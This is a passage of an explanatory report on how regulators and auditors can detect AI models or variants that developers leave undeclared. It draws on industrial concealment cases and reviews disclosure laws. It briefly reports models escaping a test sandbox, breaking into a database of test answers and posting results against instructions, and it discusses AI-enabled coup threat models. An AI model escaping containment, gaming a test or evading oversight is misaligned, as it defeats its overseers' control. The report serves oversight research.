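# Detecting undisclosed AI models and projects when overseeing AI developers

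## What an overseer is shown and what can be missing

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, develop the most capable AI models. An overseer is any outside body with some right to check their work, such as a regulator, a legislature, an auditor, or a private assessor that examines a developer's models or practices, usually by agreement with the developer. Most of what an overseer examines comes from the developer itself, including the models, the test results and the declaration, which is the developer's formal statement of its models, training runs, uses and computing sites. Detecting undisclosed models and projects means finding out whether the developer left out anything it had a duty to declare or had agreed to declare.

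A company might give an assessor access to what it calls its most capable internal model. The assessor can learn a good deal about that model from several weeks of testing, but the tests won't show whether the company has a better one running on other machines.

Overseers care about unreleased models because these models can already do harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave three reasons in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended goals while it has access to the company's systems. Testing a model just before its public launch is too late to address any of these risks.

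### Runs, checkpoints and variants

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process text and other data and adjust the weights step by step, often for months. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations such as an addition. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Ten thousand such chips running constantly at full speed would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in a hundred days, though in practice they sometimes run slower. Some laws set thresholds of roughly this size, so the FLOP count can determine whether a developer has to declare a model at all.

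Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a working model. After the long first phase of training, shorter phases shape how the model behaves. During these phases, one checkpoint can branch into several variants that differ in later training, safeguards or settings. The "helpful-only" variant, which developers train to do what users ask without the usual refusals and filters, matters most to an overseer.

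One product name can stand for many sets of weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the company reports the model's abilities and safety tests, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a helpful-only version without any safeguards. Unless it states otherwise, its evaluations concern the final snapshot with safeguards. Few readers would guess from the product name that it covers several different models.

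Internal deployment is the use of a working model inside the company without releasing it to customers, but not all researchers use this definition. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can buy the same model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count unreleased models, and also released ones that staff use with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. An assessor who asks an honest company for "all internally deployed models" could therefore get three different lists, depending on which definition the company uses.

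### Correctness and completeness

An overseer needs a declaration to be both correct, meaning every entry in it is true, and complete, meaning nothing that belongs in it is missing. The methods for checking correctness do not work for checking completeness.

Suppose a developer declares 100 models and misdescribes ten of them. An overseer who picks 20 entries at random and examines them closely has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false entries. Suppose instead that all 100 entries are accurate, but the developer left ten other models off the list. However many entries the overseer examines, the chance of picking an omitted model is zero, because the sample comes only from the list.

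To find omissions from a developer's declaration, an overseer needs a source that exists for some other reason, such as a payment record or an employee's memory of what she worked on. The overseer then checks whether everything in that source can be traced to an entry in the declaration. Anything that can't be is a possible omission. The check is only as reliable as the source is independent. If the people who drew up the declaration also chose the records, they can leave the same thing out of both.

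An assessor would also need a complete list of a company's models to confirm the claim "this is our most capable model", because the assessor would have to compare that model with every other model the company holds.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem earlier. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) historically began by checking that what a state reported was correct. The agency believes nobody can deal effectively with completeness, meaning whether the report leaves anything out, without a high level of co-operation from the state. The US Department of Energy's history of the agency (2021) lists the discovery of Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991, followed in 1995 by the IAEA Board's reaffirmation that inspectors should verify both correctness and completeness.

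Relying on a developer's co-operation is awkward because its honesty is in question and it controls much of the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) account for this in a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides, and only at the top level can they rule out material deception. They judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible. So for now, an assessor's report that it tested a company's best model relies partly on the company's word.

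### Five things that can be missing

The easiest model to omit is a later checkpoint, because training can continue after the overseer has received its copy. Anthropic put a first, early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, but most of the evaluations in its April system card concern the final snapshot. An assessor with only the February version would have had a genuine, correctly described internal model but no direct knowledge of the one Anthropic was assessing by April. A company can create this gap unintentionally, which also makes it easy to explain away.

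Failing to disclose a variant without safeguards is harder to excuse. In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic announced both, but if it had shown an overseer only Fable 5, the overseer could have concluded that the model would not help with such work, which would have been false of Mythos 5.

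According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that versions of its model GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, and a more capable pre-release model, had escaped an isolated test environment. The models broke into a database that held the answers to the test they were taking and belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. An overseer who had examined only the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have examined none of the systems involved.

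Some models never become products. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google's engineers use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. It also reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The count doesn't show how many were powerful or how many were near-copies of one another, but it suggests that a complete list of a developer's models could be long and that the public would otherwise see little of it.

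Even full access to the declared model will not reveal a separate project. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had another model that could reach gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. An assessor with every checkpoint and variant of GPT-5 would have learned nothing from them about the mathematics model. OpenAI had chosen to discuss that model publicly, but if it had kept quiet, an assessor of GPT-5 would have had no sign that it existed.

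Finally, a developer might leave out computing capacity, for example by declaring its own data centres accurately but omitting chips that it rents elsewhere. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer hiding a model in this way. In a hypothetical case, a company that rents 20,000 chips of the kind described above for three months could perform up to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the hundred-day run in the earlier calculation.

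Undisclosed projects and undisclosed model variants leave different traces. A large new project uses a great deal of computing capacity and occupies many people for months. A variant may need only a short extra phase of training, or none at all if the developer switches off an external filter. An overseer who looks only for large, unexplained training runs will miss the variants.

### Unreleased and undisclosed

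An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use. An undisclosed model is one that the developer was required or had agreed to declare to the overseer but did not. Newspaper stories about secret models are usually about unreleased models, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence of undisclosed ones.

Developers have ordinary reasons for holding models back: they need time for testing and refinement, and they may not want to sell competitors a tool that speeds up research. METR acknowledges that keeping a model's existence secret also gives some protection against theft. The length of internal use before release varies. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, they can establish only that METR had access for three weeks before release, and internal use may have lasted longer.

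Mythos Preview is the best documented case from 2026. Anthropic staff had the model for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. By then Anthropic had decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own. But the company had also given it to outside testers, including government organisations, and it published a long system card even though most people would never use the model. The delay in telling the public is not evidence that Anthropic kept the model from an overseer with a right to know.

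An accurate report can go out of date within weeks. The most capable model in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6. Before the end of that month, staff were using an early version of a model that Anthropic later called significantly more capable. Anthropic added the missing discussion in April, as its policy required when the model was released. An overseer relying on the February report in March would have been wrong about which models were in use inside the company.

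OpenAI's handling of another unreleased model is a closer case. The company celebrated the model's mathematical results in May 2026. In July it disclosed that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Transformer puts the delay at ten weeks or more. The model's existence was already public, but OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Transformer adds that no law required the company to act on it.

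In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November 2026, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources for the claim that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources describe a debate inside the companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Mills doesn't measure the gap between the models, so it is unclear what "far more powerful" means. The sources don't accuse either company of hiding a model from an overseer.

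Until now, public release has been a slow and accidental check on whether a company's disclosures were complete, because what a company kept quiet often became public within months. If companies never release their strongest models, overseers will lose that check.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is secret only from the public or also from the regulator. California has large developers report on risks from internal use to a state office, but those reports are private. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer.

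### Secrets kept by a company and secrets kept inside it

A company can hide a model from its overseers as a matter of policy, in which case its leaders know about the model and whoever signs the company's declaration knows it is false. A small group, perhaps a few executives or engineers with privileged access, can also hide a model from the company's own board and staff, and then the person who signs may believe the declaration is true.

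If the whole company is hiding a model or project, its internal records are suspect, and a signed statement is mainly useful for assigning blame later. If only a faction is hiding it, the board, the security team and most of the staff are potential allies, because the faction has deceived them too. The overseer's questions may then prompt a worried manager to investigate, rather than getting a rehearsed answer.

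Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why the faction deserves attention in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research organisation. In the past, anyone seizing power needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, so their refusal would matter much less. The danger grows if AI systems are loyal to particular individuals, if somebody has built hidden loyalties into them, or if only a few people have access to the strongest capabilities. An undeclared variant could create any of these conditions. By this argument, a declaration that satisfies the company's leadership is not enough, because a leader may be one of the plotters.

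There is serious doubt that such a plot would work, because a group small enough to keep the secret is also too small to check what its AI systems are doing. It has shut out the colleagues who would normally monitor the model, so it has to trust the model with the whole enterprise. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models broke out of a test environment and ignored a plain instruction, which makes that trust look misplaced even for a company with a full safety staff. The plotters might well lose control of the model. This is a good reason to expect fewer successful coups than the argument suggests, but an AI system that escapes a secret group's control is dangerous too, and the people best placed to stop it would not know that it existed.

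## How companies hid products from regulators and how they were found out

Companies in older industries have hidden products, test data and whole rooms from the people entitled to inspect them. Several of these cases ended in court or in a public investigation, so the details are on record. They are a better guide than the AI cases known so far, which are milder and still have some unsettled facts.

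### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving. On the road the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company deceived the EPA, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and its customers.

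Volkswagen's trick depended on the emissions test being predictable. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the clues the software used: steering wheel position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on a test bench runs at speed on rollers while nobody steers, which almost never happens on a road.

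The affected models go back to the 2009 model year, and the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* describes a "decade-long scheme". Throughout this period, the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles each year at its laboratory in Michigan. The tests showed no problem because the software could recognise when a vehicle was being tested in a laboratory.

The first sign of trouble came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels (a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5) on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The Jetta exceeded the US limit by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly kept within it. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the standard on the road, so the instruments and the roads could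 not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

These figures did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because a faulty part could also make a car pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen at first denied using a defeat device, the legal term for such software. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted using one only after both agencies had investigated and demanded an explanation. The agencies had unusually strong leverage because they were withholding the approval Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 diesels. Volkswagen made the admission in September 2015, and the EPA issued its violation notice on the 18th.

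The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars at about 590,000 and reports criminal penalties of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees. The company was convicted on three counts, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, the Justice Department said at sentencing. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported an estimated total cost of about $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks.

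A regulator who tests an AI model only through access the developer has set up is in much the same position as the EPA's laboratory. The West Virginia team had an advantage that the overseer of an unreleased model lacks, because Jettas were available to anyone.

### Uber's two tools

Volkswagen's software recognised the test. Uber, the ride-hailing company, built a tool called Greyball that recognised the tester.

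Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits, and city officials tried to book rides to catch it. Uber used data from its app and other techniques to work out which customers were probably officials, then blocked their requests with a tool called Greyball. To the officials, it would have looked as if no driver was available. Uber stopped using Greyball in Portland in April 2015, once the city had approved its service, but the practice stayed secret for almost two more years.

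In March 2017, *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (The New York Times, 2017) exposed Uber's Greyball programme, which had run for years in many cities. The article relied on current and former Uber employees. Portland then opened its own investigation, and the city's transportation director reported the results in April (Treat, 2017, *Greyball Audit Report*). Uber had evaded 16 officials, according to Firstpost. The city imposed no fines, though its transportation officials recommended stronger enforcement (Fortune, 2017).

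Bloomberg reported that Uber used its other tool, Ripley, to protect documents in offices outside the United States from spring 2015 until late 2016. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber's Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018) describes a raid in May 2015, when about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority entered the Montreal office with a warrant. Managers trained for this paged a number in San Francisco, and staff at headquarters remotely logged off every computer in the office. According to The Drive's *Uber Reportedly Had System to Stymie Police Raids*, the investigators left without the documents their warrant covered.

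The Quebec investigators must have known that something had gone wrong, since the computers had locked in front of them, but they could not see that Uber had a standing system for doing this abroad. The system became public in January 2018, when people with knowledge of the events talked to Bloomberg. On the day the article appeared, an Uber spokeswoman confirmed to reporters that the tool had existed and said it was no longer in use, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018).

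Uber's defenders reasonably point out that many companies shut down their computers during a raid, and a company may have a legitimate interest in reading a warrant before it hands anything over. Keeping the computers locked until the investigators give up is harder to defend.

### Theranos and the room downstairs

Theranos, a Californian company, sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a fingertip because they ran on machines it had designed. Those machines could handle only a small number of tests, and the company ran the great majority on commercial analysers, some of which it had modified. It hid this from patients, business partners and the investors who had given it more than $700 million.

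Theranos also hid its own machines from inspectors. Its laboratory had commercial analysers in one area and the company's devices in another, downstairs. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who investigated the company, wrote that when a state inspector visited in late 2013, staff had orders not to enter or leave the downstairs room. The inspector saw a working laboratory with standard equipment but not the company's devices, which most needed checking.

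Theranos similarly used commercial analysers for its proficiency tests, although it was using its own devices for some patients. In these tests, an outside body sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows and compares their answers. An AI developer would be doing the same if it gave an assessor one variant of a model while its staff used another.

Two young employees reported the company to regulators. Tyler Shultz wrote to New York State's health department about the proficiency tests in 2014, using an assumed name, but the company carried on for more than a year. Erika Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived that month. Carreyrou, who had been talking to former employees since early in the year, published his first article in October.

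Federal inspectors confirmed the problems, and in January 2016 their agency told Theranos that its failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company later voided two years of results from its own devices. In January 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to a little over eleven years in prison. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, received almost thirteen years.

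State and federal inspectors visited the same company less than two years apart and reached opposite conclusions. The federal inspectors arrived with a letter from someone who had worked in the laboratory, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Ranbaxy's drug data

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave regulators false data, including data on stability, meaning whether a drug keeps its strength and purity over time. Manufacturers test this by storing samples at a set temperature and analysing them at intervals, for instance after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy admitted that it had done some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and others on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart.

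It isn't clear when the practice began, but it was under way by 2004, when inspectors working for the World Health Organization found fraud at a contractor that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. A worried Ranbaxy executive asked one of his managers, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how far the problem went inside the company. Thakur's team found fabricated data for many products sold in many countries. The executive took the findings to the board and soon left the company, and Thakur resigned in 2005.

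In August of that year Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. The agency now knew where to look, but it still had to gather its own proof. Its inspectors went to two Indian factories in early 2006, and in September 2008 it blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs. In May 2013, almost eight years after Thakur's first message, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received over $48 million under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

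The FDA's case took eight years, even though the agency had a source with first-hand knowledge, legal power to inspect, and a company whose factories could not move. An overseer with a tip about a hidden AI model should therefore not expect the tip alone to settle much. A model's weights are also far easier to move or delete than a factory's paperwork.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

The best-measured case in AI involves a ranking website rather than a regulator. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a high ranking is valuable publicity. On 4 March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 each reached the top.

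The site let companies test unreleased models under false names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues repeatedly collected random pairings from the site and worked out which company was behind each of these models, largely by asking the models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google over the period they studied. Meta had 16 more variants on a separate leaderboard for images, bringing its total to 43.

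The method's weakness is that a model can be wrong about who made it. Singh and colleagues still call their estimate conservative, because a random sample will miss variants that appeared only briefly and the count left out some of the site's specialised leaderboards. Several of them worked at Cohere, a competitor that had submitted four private variants of its own during the same months. A rival has a motive to examine the practice closely as well as to make it look bad, and anyone could have collected the same pairings.

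Private testing can distort a ranking even if no variant is specially built for it. Each score contains some random error because the site has a limited number of votes. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will, on average, be about two standard errors above the true one by chance alone.

Meta hid these tests from rivals and the public for a few weeks, but the site's operators knew about them throughout. Part of this became public in April, when Meta released Llama 4. Meta said in its announcement that the highly ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and outside developers soon noticed that it was not the version they could download. The site's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected of companies, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta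 replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower.

The operators objected to the study, which they said contained factual errors. They said that each company could decide how many variants to submit, that they had been open about testing unreleased models since March 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. The last argument is reasonable for a single model, but it is a weak answer to the objection that a company may test dozens and publish only the best score. The operators did not dispute that private testing took place, which is what matters for detecting undisclosed models.

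### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. It is disputed whether this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without the board's approval.

The first public trace was a user's complaint about the chatbot's behaviour, posted on Microsoft's own forum on 23 November 2022 and later found by Fortune (2023). Nobody reading it could have known which model was responsible. When the chatbot, code-named Sydney, became notorious the following February, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". Microsoft had used the name Sydney for several models over those years, so this statement was true but did not show which model was running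 in late 2022.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the connection public in a report carried by NZ Herald. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get approval before the test, and that the safety board learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely. He said the board then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesman denied this, saying that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a review.

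Kokotajlo's evidence was second-hand and alone would not outweigh a direct denial. But Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, reached the same conclusion in a book based on insider accounts. According to a summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had failed to tell his board. Later sworn testimony also contradicts Microsoft's denial. Together these accounts are persuasive, although some may come from the same few people.

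The directors also complained about an incorrect statement. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Courthouse News reported from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI that another former director, Tasha McCauley, gave much the same account in a video deposition, though she spoke of variants of ChatGPT. Both women had voted to dismiss Altman, so they are not neutral witnesses. But a safety board's approvals ought to leave a written record, which would be a better check on such a claim than memory.

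Leaderboards and companies' internal safety boards are not overseers, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI developer withholding a model from a regulator or assessor that had a right to see it. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because until recently hardly any outside body had such a right, and a successful concealment would not appear in the public record.

### Who noticed first

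Sorting the cases by first signal gives the following picture.

| Case | First signal | What confirmed it | Roughly how long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Physical measurement on the road | Volkswagen's admission, while regulators withheld approval of new cars | 2009 models until September 2015 |
| Uber, Greyball | Journalists, with insiders as sources | Portland's own investigation | December 2014 to March 2017 |
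| Uber, Ripley | Journalists, with insiders as sources | Uber's spokeswoman, the same day | Spring 2015 to January 2018 |
| Theranos | Insider | Federal laboratory inspectors | Late 2013 to autumn 2015 |
| Ranbaxy | Insider, after inspectors caught a contractor | FDA inspections, then a guilty plea | Unknown start; first report to the FDA in August 2005 |
| Llama 4 variants | Rival, in part; Meta had disclosed one variant itself | The leaderboard's operators | Weeks |
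| GPT-4 in India | Insider; users had noticed odd behaviour | Book based on insider accounts, later testimony | Late 2022 to June 2024 |

In every case where the hidden thing stayed inside the company, the information came from people who worked there, even when a journalist published it. Outsiders took their own measurements only when the public could use the product, as with the Jetta and the unnamed models on Chatbot Arena. AI developers also leave some physical traces. For example, outside groups have counted the gas turbines at one of xAI's data centres from the air. Inspectors were rarely the first to notice, but they gathered most of the proof at Theranos and Ranbaxy.

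An overseer can't use the table to estimate how often each signal works, because it includes only concealments that failed. Suppose that companies carry out 20 large concealments that each need hundreds of people, and 100 small ones that are each known to a handful of engineers. If half of the large ones and one in twenty of the small ones come to light, the public would learn of ten large cases and five small ones. It would conclude that most concealments involve a lot of people, when five out of six do not.

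The known cases do look like large concealments. Uber had trained managers at hundreds of offices to call headquarters during a raid, and Theranos had to tell its laboratory staff which door to avoid. An engineer who keeps an undeclared variant of a model may not need to tell anybody. The durations in the table have the same bias, because they leave out the longest-lasting concealments, which nobody has found yet.

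## What developers must declare under current law

As of December 2026, California and the European Union have disclosure rules in force, New York's take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. None of these laws seems to require a complete list of a developer's models. They mostly require an account of risks, so the developer decides which models to mention.

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to make disclosures. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, noted in a September 2026 explainer that a company that sees alarming behaviour during a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the event also falls under another law, for example because it exposed personal data.

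### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes its heaviest duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that earn more than $500 million a year.

Such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer picks another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

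SB 53 doesn't say whether a summary has to name the models. It does require a company to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages these risks. Suppose a company uses eight models internally, and its framework calls for a full assessment of only the two strongest. It could send an accurate summary about those two every quarter without mentioning the other six, and the office would have no reason to think they existed.

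SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new model, but only when they make the model available to third parties other than outside testers. They don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the report covers whether the incident involved internal use. A regulator might first hear of an unannounced model this way, but the definition is narrow. Apart from actual catastrophic harm, theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or gets hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

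SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check the quarterly summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no right under the law to inspect a company or test its models. The state can sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist who knows about a model can't request them to check whether the company mentioned it.

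*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested before SB 53 passed, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and called third-party evaluations a key instrument. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't make them use any.

Developers' reports leave a written record that regulators can hold against them later, so Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. However, a false summary harms the developer only if someone has reason to doubt it. Ranbaxy's false stability data helped convict the company, but only after an insider had told the FDA where to look.

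### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and to address models that get around oversight in their frameworks. The summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours.

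According to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November. The first quarterly summaries have therefore yet to appear. A register of developers helps an overseer notice a missing company but won't reveal a missing model.

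In June 2025, lawmakers in both New York and Illinois were considering bills with annual third-party audits, as Bommasani and colleagues noted. New York's final law seems to rely on what developers report, but Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, is due to require annual independent audits from 2028. Those auditors would be the first outsiders that any US state requires frontier developers to let in. How useful they are for finding omissions will depend on whether they are allowed to choose which records to see.

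### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model before it exists. If the Commission discovers a model that should have been reported but wasn't, it can designate the model as posing a systemic risk.

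Developers can show that they meet their other duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send a report on each model they bring to market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories must also report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity.

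Unlike California's office, the Commission can check what it receives. Article 91 lets it demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

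These powers work best on models the Commission already knows about, because an evaluation has to start with a particular model. Article 91 may be more useful for finding omissions. It seems to let the Commission request a list of every training run above 10^25 FLOP, since the Commission can't otherwise tell whether a developer has made all the notifications it owed. The developer could object that the Act's duties apply to models it puts on the EU market, and that a model it keeps for its own staff may not be covered.

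### Federal rules, abandoned and proposed

The US government once planned to require companies to report more than any of these laws do. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI models and computing clusters. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report, every quarter, any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would also have had to report any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 FLOP a second, roughly 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP a second each. The bureau could then have asked them about matters such as security and test results.

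President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. The rule would still have relied on honest answers, but an overseer could have compared the declared clusters and planned training runs with chip sales or electricity use. SB 53 does not require developers to declare clusters or planned runs.

Congress is considering the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports. The bill grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER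 Act* (2026).

The bill would require large developers to register every year, but the form covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. A developer could complete it accurately without disclosing what it was training. The bill would also require a quarterly summary of internal-use risk, much like California's, except that the Under Secretary would have to approve any schedule other than quarterly.

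Incident reporting would change more. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, which would include any loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, even if no one was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

Large developers would also hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would hire a government-licensed verification organisation as well. This organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. Its lead assessor would have to certify that the report omits nothing material, and the report would have to describe any important limits on what the organisation could see.

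The bill doesn't tell auditors to look for missing models, but it requires a developer's framework to apply to each of its frontier models, which an auditor can't confirm without knowing what all of them are. A determined auditor could use that clause to demand an inventory and the records behind it, because the bill gives auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary, but others could accept the models the company presented.

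As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, without the full text, under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and wants new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build other models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

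Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing, so it would miss most of the cases relevant here. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

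### Two proposals for what to declare

California, New York and the EU ask developers about their internal use of AI models but give them little guidance on what to write. In 2026, two groups of researchers suggested what developers could include.

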